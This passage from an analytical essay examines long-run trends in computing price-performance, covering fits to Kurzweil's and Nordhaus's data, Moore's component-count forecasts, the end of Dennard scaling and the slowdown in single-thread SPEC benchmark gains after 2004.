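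To choose among the remaining models, the researchers used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), on which lower scores are better:

- BIC = (number of parameters) × ln(number of data points) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

The first term penalises extra parameters. In a series of 40 points, each one has to make the data about six times as probable to offset its penalty. Including the terms that describe the errors, constant growth has four parameters, the two curves have five and the line with a break has six. Despite its larger penalty, the line with a break scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. But the differences were so small that Nagy and colleagues called the comparison inconclusive.

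They still doubted that a line with a break would forecast well, since a model that allows one new trend gives no reason to rule out another. They quoted the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments." A smooth curve avoids that problem only if there is some reason to expect the acceleration to continue. Their appendix derives the hyperbola from a model in which an innovation arrives once all of its many requirements are met. But the model can also produce constant or slowing growth, depending on λ, and the only evidence for a negative λ is the historical data.

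### One century, two futures

It is easy to see why the scores were so close. The line below has a single break in 1957 and follows Kurzweil's equation as closely as possible up to 2000:

- log₁₀ *S* = −5.25 + 0.106 × (year − 1900) up to 1957, rising by 0.194 a year after that

Its doubling time is 2.8 years before the break and 1.6 years afterwards.

| Year | log₁₀ *S*, Kurzweil's equation | log₁₀ *S*, line with one break | Equation divided by line |
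|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | −5.0 | −5.3 | 1.8 |
| 1920 | −3.3 | −3.1 | 0.6 |
| 1940 | −1.2 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1960 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1980 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| 2000 | 9.4 | 9.1 | 1.8 |
| 2010 | 12.1 | 11.1 | 10 |
| 2020 | 15.1 | 13.0 | 110 |
| 2030 | 18.4 | 15.0 | 3,100 |

Throughout the twentieth century, the two fits stay within a factor of two of each other, which is less than the factor of three by which estimates for a single early machine can differ. After 2000 the gap widens by a factor of about 5 in the first decade, 11 in the second and 28 in the third.

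Growth within the century gives a further check, because a smooth curve implies that every decade should be faster than the one before. Nordhaus's logarithmic rates do not follow that pattern:

| Period | Nordhaus, rate per year | Kurzweil's equation, rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 1% | 23% (from 1900) |
| 1945–55 | 45% | 31% |
| 1955–65 | 43% | 35% |
| 1965–75 | 36% | 40% |
| 1975–85 | 22% | 45% |
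| 1985–95 | 74% | 51% |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 58% |

Between 1945 and 1985 Nordhaus's rate halved, while the rate in the equation rose by nearly half. Sandberg and Bostrom used a dataset that does not seem to draw on Moravec's, and AI Impacts reports that they too found slower growth in the 1970s and 1980s, followed by an acceleration to tenfold growth every 3.5 years. This slowdown is good evidence against smooth acceleration, and equally against a single break in the 1940s or 1950s, since neither pattern includes a later slowdown. Several changes of rate, some upward and some downward, fit the post-war record better.

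### What happened after 2000

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, extends Kurzweil's plot to 2023 with one graphics card. The AMD RX 7600 cost $269.99 and could perform 21.4 trillion FLOP/s, or about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000. The post treats the card as on trend and puts the current doubling time at 0.93 years. It argues that published estimates are longer, at two to three years, because they cover only the GPU era, which is one S-curve among many. It projects that price-performance will rise about a thousandfold by 2030 if acceleration continues, compared with tenfold under ordinary exponential growth.

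Kurzweil's published equation gives 1.1 × 10¹⁶ for 2023, about 135 times what the card delivers, and had already passed the card's level in 2016. The essay *Halfway to the Singularity* likewise finds that Kurzweil's own later data fell two orders of magnitude short of his prediction for 2023. The line with one break gives 4 × 10¹³ for that year, half the card's value, even though it was matched only to the curve before 2000. A single card is a small sample, and a floating-point operation is not equivalent to an instruction on an early computer. Adjusting the card's price for inflation would narrow the gap with Kurzweil's equation by less than a factor of two.

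The thousandfold forecast is also higher than the post's own doubling time implies. Doubling every 0.93 years gives a factor of about 180 over seven years, and Kurzweil's equation gives 260 from 2023 to 2030. A thousandfold gain would require an average doubling time of 0.7 years. When a commenter questioned the figure, the author replied that the fit to Kurzweil's curve was by eye and that a hundredfold gain was a plausible lower limit.

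Some commenters objected that transistors are approaching the size of atoms. The author answered that prices can fall even if chips stop getting faster, and another commenter pointed to reported profit margins of 80 to 90 percent on Nvidia's chips. If competition eliminated a 90 percent margin, price-performance would rise tenfold, but this would be a one-time jump. Selling at no profit would have cut AMD's prices by less than 2 percent in 2023, when, according to another reply, its operating income was $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion.

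A commenter who had worked as a chip designer offered the most direct challenge to continued acceleration. Using Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware for a given number of FLOP/s, the commenter worked out how long each successive hundredfold gain had taken:

| Period | Years for a hundredfold gain | Doubling time | Gain over the same years in Kurzweil's equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2003 | 6 | 0.9 years | 31-fold |
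| 2003–2012 | 9 | 1.4 years | 290-fold |
| 2012–2023 | 11 | 1.7 years | 2,500-fold |

The three intervals are based on only four data points. If the 2003 and 2012 machines each offered about a quarter of the listed price-performance, the doubling time would have been a steady 1.3 years throughout.

Errors of that size are quite possible. When AI Impacts examined the list in 2015, it found few citations and could not confirm the newest entry in half an hour of searching. That entry was less than a tenth of any price it had found elsewhere. The list as it stood then showed prices falling by 5.7 orders of magnitude since 1997. Combined with the commenter's figures, this would mean that price-performance improved fiftyfold between 2012 and 2015 and then only twofold in the next eight years.

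The four points are therefore weak evidence of a steady slowdown. They are better evidence against Kurzweil's equation, because the data would have to be off by a factor of 25 to match it from 2012 to 2023.

Moravec also became more cautious. By 2009 he was writing that cost reductions had "abated" since 1990, and he had pushed back his forecast for human-level hardware (Grace 2015). Blok tracked the prices of computer components for years in *Trends in Computing (2011)*. In a later note on the data to 2021, he described a "dramatic slowdown."

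### How the choice of data changes the shape

Estimates of progress before the Second World War largely determine whether the 1940s look like a break. Kurzweil's equation gives a 6,000-fold gain between 1900 and 1940, and Moravec has a thousandfold gain in speed. Nordhaus found only a fivefold fall in cost between hand calculation and the machines of 1900 to 1939. The larger the pre-war gain, the more post-war growth looks like a continuation of earlier acceleration.

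Much of the difference probably comes from wages. Moravec and Kurzweil divide speed by the machine's price, whereas Nordhaus adds the operator's wages to that price. The machine's price alone is better suited to forecasting what a hardware budget will buy, and the 1940s break is smaller by that measure.

The long series also share much of their data, so any agreement among them about the early machines is not independent confirmation. The source list for Kurzweil's plot *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm* includes Moravec's data, and AI Impacts traces much of Nordhaus's data and most of Koh and Magee's MIPS figures to Moravec.

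The estimated growth rate also depends on how speed is measured. AI Impacts estimates that since the 1940s price-performance has grown tenfold about every 5 years when measured in instructions per second and every 7.7 years in FLOP/s. Several datasets support the first figure, but the second comes from Sandberg and Bostrom alone. Wikipedia's list gave tenfold growth in FLOP/s every 4 years, but AI Impacts set that figure aside because the list had only two entries from before 1990.

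Sandberg and Bostrom also found that FLOP/s rose as the 0.89th power of instructions per second, which would raise their own figure for instructions from 5.6 to 6.3 years. The change of unit therefore accounts for only about a third of the gap between 5.6 and 7.7 years. The rest presumably reflects differences in the machines and years covered.

For recent chips, the choice of which operation to count can matter even more than the choice between instructions and FLOP/s. The LessWrong post lists Nvidia's RTX 4090 card at about 83 trillion operations per second. A commenter pointed out that the card's specialised matrix units can reach 661 trillion in an 8-bit number format, or twice that if the program can skip certain zeros. A series that switched from the 83 trillion figure to the highest one would rise by a factor of 16 without any new hardware.

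Record and average price-performance can also grow at different rates. Moravec noticed that the spread between good and bad machines narrowed in the 1990s, probably because competition drove out the poor ones. If the typical machine offered a tenth of the best machine's price-performance in 1985 and a third of it in 1995, it improved by 12 percentage points a year more than the best one. Nordhaus used all kinds of machines, so some of the fast growth he found for that decade may have been typical machines catching up with the best.

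Using only record-setting data does not settle the shape of the trend either. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) also relies on record-setting performance, but it models long-run improvement as a constant rate and treats S-shaped stretches as short-term noise.

Finally, the average growth rate depends on when the series starts. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, extended Koh and Magee's series to 2014 and saw a continuing exponential trend in MIPS per dollar. Based on AI Impacts' reading of their chart, a tenfold gain took an average of about 7.3 years counting from the 1890s, 5.2 years from 1940 and 4 years from 2000. Those averages suggest acceleration, but in Nordhaus's data, a series that began in 1975 would show growth speeding up, and one that began in 1985 would show it slowing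 down.

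## Component counts: Moore's change from one-year to two-year doubling

In 1975, when the number of components per chip was still doubling about once a year, Gordon Moore predicted that growth would slow and named the cause. By contrast, curves fitted to past machines can show a change of rate only after it has happened, and they don't explain why it happened.

### Five chips and a forecast

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) looked for the number of components per circuit that minimized the cost of each component. Adding transistors or resistors to a small circuit lowered the cost of each one, because they shared a piece of silicon and a package. Beyond some number, so many circuits were faulty that the cost per component rose again. The optimum was about 50 components in 1965, and Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975.

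Even in his original forecast, Moore expected the number of components per chip to grow faster than the cost per component fell. The number would rise from 50 to 1,000 by 1970, a logarithmic rate of 0.60 a year, while the cost would fall to a tenth, a rate of 0.46 a year.

Many customers doubted that large circuits would work. As Moore (2006) recalls in *Moore's Law at 40*, they argued that only 10 to 20 percent of transistors came off the production line working, so even at 20 percent, a circuit with eight transistors would work about once in 390,000 attempts. Moore countered in his 1965 article that ordinary integrated circuits already had yields comparable to those of single transistors.

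EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* identifies the products behind the five points on Moore's graph, all from his employer, Fairchild:

| Year | Device | Components | Doublings since 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 | 0 |
| 1962 | Logic gate | 7 | 2.8 |
| 1963 | Half-shift register | 18 | 4.2 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop (stores one bit) | 34 | 5.1 |
| 1965 | Decade counter | 58 | 5.9 |

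The 1963 entry is inferred. A photograph that Moore's colleague Harry Sello took in 1967 shows a 33-component chip in the 1963 position, but the point on the graph corresponds to 18 components.

The component count doubled 5.9 times in six years. This rate doesn't depend on counting a single transistor as a chip, because the data from 1962 to 1965 also give one doubling a year. The forecast for 1975 extends the same rate to 16 doublings after 1959, which gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536, components.

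Five products from one manufacturer were thin evidence for a ten-year forecast, but the forecast was roughly accurate. Sello's photograph includes Fairchild chips from 1966 and 1967 with about 125 and 264 components, or 7.0 and 8.0 doublings from a single component. By 1975 the most complex chip on Moore's graph had about 32,000 components, or 15 doublings. Moore later said that there had been nine doublings in the ten years instead of ten, according to the Computer History Museum's *The 40th Anniversary of Moore's Law with Gordon Moore and Carver Mead*.

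### Where the growth came from

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the growth since 1959 into three sources. Chips had become larger. Manufacturers were drawing finer lines, so each component took up less room. And engineers were wasting less of the chip's area, which he credited to "circuit and device cleverness." The factors multiply, so their doublings add up:

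| Source of growth, 1959–75 | Factor | Doublings | Years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Circuit and device cleverness | about 100 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| All three | about 65,000 | 16 | 1.0 |
| Larger chips and finer lines only | 640 | 9.3 | 1.7 |

Halving the width of lines and the gaps between them lets four times as many components fit in the same area. Between 1961 and 1975, line widths shrank from about 25 micrometres to 5, which made room for 25 times as many components. Moore's fitted trend gives a 32-fold increase for the slightly longer period from 1959.

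Moore saw no obstacle to larger chips or finer lines in the next few years. He expected less from cleverness, because it had worked by eliminating wasted space and little was left. Early chips used much of their surface for wiring and for barriers that isolated components from one another. The most complex chip of 1975 was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a memory that passes packets of electric charge from one cell to the next. It needed no contacts inside the array, so its cells could sit almost as close together as the line width allowed. Moore thought better packing might add another factor of four at most, and only in memories that read data out in sequence.

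Without the contribution from cleverness, component counts would have doubled 9.3 times in 16 years, or once every 1.7 years. Moore forecast a doubling every two years. He explained in 2006 that he had rounded cleverness's share up to half for simplicity, which leaves eight doublings in 16 years.

The estimate for cleverness is the least certain of the three because Moore didn't measure it. He divided the total growth by the other two factors, so an error in any of those figures also affects the estimate. The total he used, 65,000, was what yearly doubling predicted. If the actual count of about 32,000 is used instead, cleverness contributed a factor of 51.

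The starting point matters even more. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, describes the transistor of 1959 as having metal lines about 76 micrometres wide and 127 micrometres apart. Relative to that device, finer dimensions alone made room for about 400 times as many components, which would leave a factor of only four to eight for cleverness. Moore excluded the transistor from his trend for line widths because its designers had not tried to make it small. This uncertainty about the past does not affect the forecast, which needs only the trends in chip area and line width.

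### A slowdown that had not happened yet

In the 1975 paper, Moore states that complexity had approximately doubled every year since the first integrated circuits. He expected this to continue for a while and the two-year doubling to begin "by the end of the decade." Later accounts often describe the slowdown as something he had already observed. Nordhaus writes that Moore thought growth had already slowed somewhat. The Computer History Museum attributes the revision to newer data that included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memories. Neither account matches the paper, in which Moore attributes the slowdown to the coming end of gains from cleverness.

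Semiconductor Digest argues that the slowdown had begun by 1975. That year's chip had half as many components as Moore's original trend line projected, but no one could have inferred a change of slope from a single deviation of that size.

Moore's forecast delayed the slowdown because he knew what Intel was planning to sell. A CCD memory with four times the capacity was nearly ready, and another with 16 times the capacity was in development. These would have kept the component count doubling every year. Then engineers discovered that alpha particles from a chip's own packaging could erase stored bits, and that CCDs were especially vulnerable. Intel never sold the larger CCDs, and growth in component counts slowed immediately.

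The delay made a large difference to his forecast of several million components within ten years. Starting from 32,000 in 1975:

| Assumed growth after 1975 | Components in 1985 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 34 million |
| Every year until 1980, then every two years | 5.9 million |
| Every 1.7 years from 1975 | 1.9 million |
| Every two years from 1975 | 1.0 million |

Memory chips give a rough check on Moore's "several million" components. Flamm (2017) reports in *Measuring Moore's Law* that new generations of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, arrived about every three years from the mid-1970s with four times the capacity. At that pace, the 16-kilobit chip of 1976 leads to a one-megabit chip in 1985. Each bit takes a transistor and a capacitor, so the newer chip would have a little over two million components. Moore's figure was therefore somewhat high, and his own arithmetic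 without the delay would have been almost exactly right.

The faster of his two slopes also proved more accurate in the long run. In 1995 Moore expected a 64-megabit memory chip that year or the next. If each bit still counts as two components, such a chip represents 12 doublings in about 20 years, or one every 1.7 years. Physics Today likewise gives a doubling time of 20 months for bits on a memory chip. Moore concluded that he should have published the line he had calculated, without rounding, from chip area and line width.

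Transistor counts on processors grew more slowly, doubling about every two years in Our World in Data's figures. According to the Computer History Museum, a Pentium processor had nearly 5 million transistors in 1995, less than a tenth as many as a 64-megabit memory chip. A series that switched from memory chips to processors in 1995 would therefore contain a false drop equal to nearly four doublings.

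### Where 18 months comes from

In *Moore on Moore*, Moore recalled that his Intel colleague David House came up with the 18-month doubling time for computer performance. If component counts double every two years, faster transistors must raise performance by about a further 12 percent a year for it to double every 18 months.

The 18-month figure can also come from memory chips. Capacity that quadruples every three years doubles every 18 months, and Flamm describes this as the industry's de facto revision of Moore's law. A writer who gives 18 months may therefore mean computer performance or memory chip capacity, neither of which is what Moore forecast in 1975.

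Nordhaus found that computer power grew 18 percentage points a year faster than Moore's revised forecast between 1982 and 2001. He took the forecast to be a doubling every 18 months, a logarithmic rate of 46 percent a year, but Moore had forecast a doubling every two years, which is 35 percent. Against Moore's actual forecast, the gap would be about 30 percentage points a year. The correction doesn't change the growth in computer power that Nordhaus measured, but much more of that growth must have come from something other than the number of transistors.

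### Can Moore's slowdown explain the slow decade?

Nordhaus's slowest post-war decade began in 1975, the same year as Moore's change to two-year doubling. His series measures the cost of computing on whole machines, so the shared date doesn't establish a link. Doubling both a chip's area and its component count doesn't make each component cheaper if silicon costs the same per unit of area. Moore thought it roughly did, estimating that finished silicon had sold for around a billion dollars an acre throughout his career.

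For a comparison with cost, larger chips therefore have to come out of Moore's calculation, which leaves the growth in density. Finer lines and cleverness together gave 11.6 doublings of density in 16 years, or a logarithmic rate of 0.50 a year. Finer lines alone gave five doublings, or 0.22. Moore found in 1995 that line widths had stayed on almost exactly the same trend, so the lower rate applies to both decades after 1975:

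| Period | Density growth implied by Moore's factors | Nordhaus's price-performance growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–75 | 50% a year | 36% a year |
| 1975–85 | 22% a year | 22% a year |
| 1985–95 | 22% a year | 74% a year |

The close agreement in the middle row is probably accidental. Nordhaus's rate more than tripled after 1985, with no comparable speedup in the shrinking of line widths. If density had determined how fast price-performance improved, the slow decade would have continued into the 1990s.

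The 22 percent figure for density in 1975–85 also understates how quickly chips became cheaper. Flamm finds that DRAM prices fell substantially faster than 20 percent a year before 1985, partly because engineers were still finding tighter layouts for memory cells, though more slowly than before. Faster switching should have raised price-performance further. The table leaves out both effects, so chips alone should have improved price-performance by more than 22 percent.

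Nordhaus's slowdown may have started too early for Moore's explanation as well. Growth had already slowed between the 1960s and the 1970s in his comparison of median machines, although the number of components per chip was still doubling every year for most of that time. Many of the machines did not yet use advanced chips, since his data include computers built from separate transistors until 1979.

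Changes in what people bought also weakened the link between improvements in chips and improvements in computers. The median machine in Nordhaus's sample had 4.1 million bits of fast memory in the 1970s and 2.05 million in the 1980s. Memory chips were improving rapidly over those years, so the fall must reflect a shift toward smaller computers in the sample. The change to two-year doubling may have reduced growth in price-performance after 1975, but it cannot explain the whole slowdown or the recovery.

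### Density and cost per transistor since 1995

Flamm expresses the link between density and cost as an identity:

- cost per transistor = processing cost per area of good silicon × area per transistor

Each new generation of manufacturing technology traditionally reduced the smallest dimension on a chip by 30 percent. Because 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, the area per transistor halved. If silicon costs the same per unit of area, the time between generations determines how fast transistors become cheaper:

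| Time between generations | Period | Yearly fall in cost per transistor | Logarithmic rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1970s to mid-1990s | 21% | 0.23 |
| 2 years | mid-1990s to 2014 | 29% | 0.35 |
| 4 years | Intel after 2014 | 16% | 0.17 |

By this measure, progress accelerated in the mid-1990s, two decades after Moore's slowdown. Flamm credits a shared industry plan that coordinated the development of equipment and materials. Moore credits competition, saying that once companies recognised the three-year pattern, they tried to beat it. Some of Intel's acceleration came from catching up with the memory makers. It was three years behind them in adopting new technology in 1991 and drew level in 1997.

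These rates are idealised. Intel published its own version of the identity in 2015, with the confidential dollar amounts converted to an index. In it, the area per transistor shrank by 38 percent per generation from 2002 to 2012, instead of by half, because wiring took up more of the space. Over a two-year cycle this is a logarithmic rate of 0.24 a year, about what the old three-year cycle would have given with full halving. Flamm finds it puzzling that Intel reported the same 38 percent for five generations in a row and suspects the figure is a long-run trend instead of a set of measurements.

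The cost of processing silicon rose with each generation, and manufacturers periodically brought it down by moving to larger wafers, the discs of silicon from which they cut chips. The last move was to 300-millimetre wafers around 2002. The industry had expected 450-millimetre wafers about a decade later, but they had not arrived by 2017. Without them, higher processing costs offset more of the gain from smaller transistors.

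Transistors still become cheaper only if the reduction in area per transistor outweighs the increase in processing cost per unit of area. With a 38 percent shrink, processing could cost up to 61 percent more per unit of area before the cost per transistor stopped falling. If a new generation fitted only 1.3 times as many transistors into the same area and processing cost 1.5 times as much, each transistor would cost 15 percent more.

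The evidence up to 2017 pointed to a slowdown in cost reduction. Flamm found slower price declines for memory chips, custom chips from contract manufacturers and Intel's processors. The main contrary evidence also concerned Intel's processors. A slowdown does not mean that the decline ended, and prices can move differently from manufacturing costs when a seller has market power.

The more recent dispute is largely about transistor counts. Fortune (2024) reports that the number of transistors on a chip no longer doubles every two years. Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost" and claims that advanced packaging and new materials maintain this pace. Intel aims to put a trillion transistors in one package.

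A package can hold several chips, so that goal is a poor guide to cost. Putting four identical chips in a package instead of one quadruples the transistor count without changing the manufacturing cost per transistor. Moore had considered combining chips in 1965, when he wrote that large systems might prove cheaper to build from smaller circuits, packaged separately and wired together. To show that transistors are still getting cheaper, a manufacturer would have to disclose current figures for transistor density and processing costs, and Intel treated its processing costs as confidential even in 2015.

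Even a return to the two-year cycle would not fully explain recent progress in AI hardware. With full halving and constant processing costs, a two-year cycle lowers the cost per transistor at a logarithmic rate of 0.35 a year. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.40 a year from 2023 to 2025. At least some of that growth must have come from faster transistors, designs and number formats that get more arithmetic out of each transistor, or lower profit margins.

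## Processor benchmarks: slower single-thread gains after 2004

For decades, smaller transistors made each processor core faster and each transistor cheaper. Around 2004 the gains in speed shrank sharply, although manufacturers kept fitting more transistors on each chip. The main cause was heat, because Dennard scaling had broken down. Designers were also running out of ways to make one core do more per clock cycle.

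### Dennard scaling

Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM published the rule behind the earlier gains in 1974. A circuit uses energy mainly when it switches, and its power is approximately

- power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance is the electric charge a circuit holds per volt, and frequency is the number of times it switches per second. If a new generation of chips divides every dimension by a factor *k*, capacitance falls by the same factor. If designers also divide the voltage by *k*, the circuit can switch *k* times as fast. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) puts *k* at about 1.4 per generation, so *k*² is about 2.

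| Change per generation | Voltage falls by *k*, frequency rises by *k* | Voltage fixed, frequency rises by *k* | Voltage and frequency fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per circuit | 1/*k* | 1/*k* | 1/*k* |
| Voltage² | 1/*k*² | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency | *k* | *k* | 1 |
| Power per circuit | 1/*k*² | 1 | 1/*k* |
| Circuits per unit of area | *k*² | *k*² | *k*² |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | *k*², about 2 | *k*, about 1.4 |

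Under full Dennard scaling, each new chip generation runs twice as many circuits 1.4 times as fast on the same power, which accounts for the 2.8-fold gain in energy efficiency of earlier generations. If the voltage stays fixed, power per unit of area doubles. A designer who cannot remove the extra heat could fill only half the area, which leaves the old number of circuits running 1.4 times as fast, a 1.4-fold gain. The twofold gain that Gustavus Adolphus College gives for later generations lies between these figures, which implies that the voltage still fell by about a sixth each generation.

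Real chips never followed the rule exactly. *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, covers 790 processors from 17 manufacturers. It shows that voltage stayed at 5 volts for years by convention and later fell only with the square root of feature size. Between Intel's 80386 of 1985 and the Pentium 4, features shrank 16-fold, voltage fell fourfold and clock speed rose 200-fold. By the formula, power per unit of area should have risen by a factor of 16 × 200 / 4², or 200. It actually rose about 32-fold, because designers saved power in ways such as stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip. Some of the speed gained before 2004 therefore came from letting chips run hotter. That could not continue, because air cooling can remove only about 130 watts from a chip.

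### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, whose height is called the threshold voltage. Heat gives electrons a range of energies, so a few can always cross the barrier while the transistor is off. According to the National Research Council, this leakage current grows about tenfold for every 0.1-volt cut in the threshold voltage.

Threshold voltages were once around 0.8 volts, where leakage was negligible. Cutting them to 0.3 volts would multiply leakage by 100,000. By the 90-nanometre generation of the early 2000s, leakage was adding noticeably to chips' total power consumption, and engineers almost stopped lowering the threshold. They then had to keep the supply voltage up too, because a transistor switches more slowly when its supply voltage is closer to the threshold.

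Cooling a chip reduces leakage, but for most computers the refrigeration costs more than it saves. New materials don't remove the limit either, since transistors made from nanotubes or graphene also control current with an energy barrier. This physical limit was a good reason to expect a lasting slowdown in the mid-2000s, whereas a manufacturing problem might have caused only a delay.

### Fewer instructions to run in parallel

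A core can also become faster by working on several instructions at once. Pipelining divides each instruction into stages, as on an assembly line, and wider designs start several instructions per tick. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, estimates that processors once took 4 to 10 ticks per instruction and later completed 4 or more instructions per tick.

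A 15-stage processor core that starts four instructions per clock cycle needs about 60 instructions in progress. By Hennessy's estimate, about 15 of them are branches, where the next instruction depends on a result that isn't ready yet. The core predicts each result and continues. If each prediction is right 95 percent of the time, all 15 are right only 46 percent of the time. Raising that to 90 percent requires 99.3 percent accuracy on each branch. After a wrong prediction, the core discards the work that followed, wasting the energy used for it.

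Finding more parallelism within a program therefore took ever more hardware and power. Intel's rule of thumb, Pollack's rule, was that doubling the transistors in a core made it about 50 percent faster. After removing the effect of faster transistors from their data, Danowitz and colleagues found that performance rose as the 0.37 power of the transistor count, so doubling the count added only 29 percent. Built with the same manufacturing technology, a Pentium 4 would be about six times as fast as Intel's earlier i486 but would use 23 times as much power.

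Designers had also raised clock speeds by doing less work in each clock cycle. According to the National Research Council, a cycle lasted 60 to 90 switching delays of a standard circuit at the end of the 1980s, but only 12 to 25 by 2003–04. A fourfold gain over 15 years adds 9 percentage points a year to the logarithmic growth rate. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that without this reduction, processors in the early 2010s would have run at only about 500 megahertz. Dividing the work further would have brought little extra speed and used much more power, so this source of growth was temporary, like the packing gains that Moore expected to run out in the 1970s.

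### The benchmark record

The best long record of processor speed comes from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body that publishes sets of real programs for timing computers. Its 2000 edition had 12 programs that work mainly with whole numbers, called the integer suite, and 14 that rely on floating-point arithmetic. SPEC says its current suites test the processor, the memory system and the compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, so a better compiler can raise a score on unchanged hardware. Because SPEC replaces the programs every few years, a long series needs conversion factors between editions, like those in Nordhaus's index.

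The National Research Council found that scores in both suites grew by more than 50 percent a year until about 2004 and much more slowly afterwards. Hennessy and David Patterson give growth rates by period in their computer architecture textbook. The opening chapter of its newest edition, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), extends their chart of integer scores to 2022. The 2019 rates below come from Florida State University's *Concepts Introduced in Chapter 1*, lecture slides that reproduce the earlier chart's caption.

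| Period | Yearly growth, 2019 edition | Yearly growth, 2026 edition | Doubling time at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–86 | 22% | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–11 | 23% | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–15 | under 12% | under 12% | over 6 years |
| From 2015 | 3.5% | 9% | 8.0 years |

At the newer rates, processor speed rose about 15-fold from 2003 to 2022. If it had kept growing 52 percent a year, it would have risen about 2,850-fold.

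The acceleration in 1986 comes within a year of Nordhaus's second break, which he could not explain by an invention comparable to the electronic computer. In their textbook, Hennessy and Patterson attribute the acceleration to RISC processors, introduced in the early 1980s, whose simpler instructions made pipelining and fast on-chip memory easier to exploit. Intel later adopted many of the same ideas. Hennessy and Patterson estimate that by 2003 these designs had made processors 7.5 times as fast as better technology alone would have done.

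Faster processors explain only part of the acceleration Nordhaus found. The logarithmic growth rate of SPEC scores rose by about 20 percentage points, compared with 53 points for speed per dollar in his figures. Lower prices and the move to smaller computers presumably account for much of the rest. Nordhaus used SPEC scores for some later machines, so the two series are not independent evidence.

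In *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012), the programmer Jeff Preshing used 5,052 SPEC results for 715 processor models and drew a trend line by eye through the mainstream ones. Integer speed rose 28-fold between 1996 and 2004, or 52 percent a year, but only 4.6-fold over the next eight years, or 21 percent a year. Growth in floating-point speed fell even more, from 64 to 21 percent a year.

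A comparison of two machines on Preshing's line shows that the remaining growth came from doing more work per clock tick. A Pentium 4 from February 2004 ran at 3.2 gigahertz and scored 8.1, while a Pentium G850 from June 2011 ran at 2.9 gigahertz and scored 31.7. The newer chip was almost four times as fast despite its slower clock, so it completed about 4.3 times as much of the benchmark per tick. Danowitz and colleagues also found that new designs kept improving single-core speed after allowing for clock speed and the size of on-chip memory.

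Thompson (2020) compares a 25-megahertz processor from 1985 with a 3-gigahertz one from 2002, a 120-fold gain in 17 years. At that rate, a processor in 2018 would have run at about 270 gigahertz. The actual 2018 chip that Thompson lists had six cores at 4 gigahertz each, for a total of only 24 gigahertz.

### Why the later rates disagree

Published estimates of annual growth in single-thread performance after 2004 range from below zero to 23 percent. When Preshing made his calculation, Bill Dally of Nvidia put growth at about 5 percent a year, and a chart by Chuck Moore of AMD suggested that performance had started to fall.

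The estimates disagree partly because many SPEC scores no longer come from a single core. Compilers can automatically split parts of a program among cores, and SPEC allows this if the manufacturer discloses it. This became so common that excluding every such score would have left Preshing with no results for Intel's Core i3, i5 and i7 processors. Instead, he removed the six programs that seemed to benefit most. Keeping them raised the newer scores by up to 25 percent, but it also changed the conversion factors for older scores, so the trend hardly changed.

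Software changes alone raised scores on libquantum, a simulation of a quantum computer, 18-fold on one Intel design, according to Danowitz and colleagues. Libquantum was one of 12 programs in SPEC's 2006 integer suite, which combined their scores with a geometric mean, so this gain would multiply the overall score by the twelfth root of 18, a 27 percent increase. Spread over five years, that would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth. Hennessy and Patterson warn that the fastest results since 2007 all used automatic parallelisation. The growth rates they give for the years after 2007 therefore probably overstate the growth in speed per core.

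The growth rate in their textbook changed from 3.5 to 9 percent a year because the two figures cover different years. The older rate covered only the first few years after 2015 and was calculated before there were enough scores on SPEC's 2017 suite to plot. If it was right for 2015–18, growth must have recovered to about 13 percent a year between 2018 and 2022 to give the newer average. Some of that recovery may be due to extra cores, because typical chips in the chart went from four cores to as many as eight. Thompson's figure of 4 percent for 2015–18 doesn't independently confirm the low rate, since his series closely follows the 2019 textbook from 2003 on. Extending the older rate from 2015 to 2022 gives a total gain of 27 percent, compared with 83 percent at the newer rate.

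The measured trend also depends on which machines are included. Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) fits a separate trend to all the integer results for each edition of the benchmark, whereas Hennessy and Patterson follow the fastest processors.

| First year of the SPEC edition | Yearly growth over its lifetime |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 26.2% |
| 1995 | 25.9% |
| 2000 | 14.2% |
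| 2007 | 13.9% |
| 2017 | 10.5% |

For the decade from 2007, the textbook's rates average about 16 percent a year, close to Shape of Code's 13.9 percent. The two differ mainly in the 1990s, when Shape of Code's growth is only half as fast. Expensive workstations may be the reason. In Preshing's data, some of them were up to eight times as fast as mainstream computers on floating-point programs until 2002. If fast workstations made up a larger share of a benchmark edition's early results than of its later ones, a single trend line through all the results would be too flat.

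Growth slowed in both sets of figures, but by very different amounts. The logarithmic growth rate fell from 0.23 a year in the 1990s to 0.10 since 2017 in Shape of Code's figures, and from 0.42 to 0.09 in those from Hennessy and Patterson's textbook. None of these sources used a formal test to date the break. The textbook places it in 2003, Preshing in 2004 and Shape of Code around 2007.

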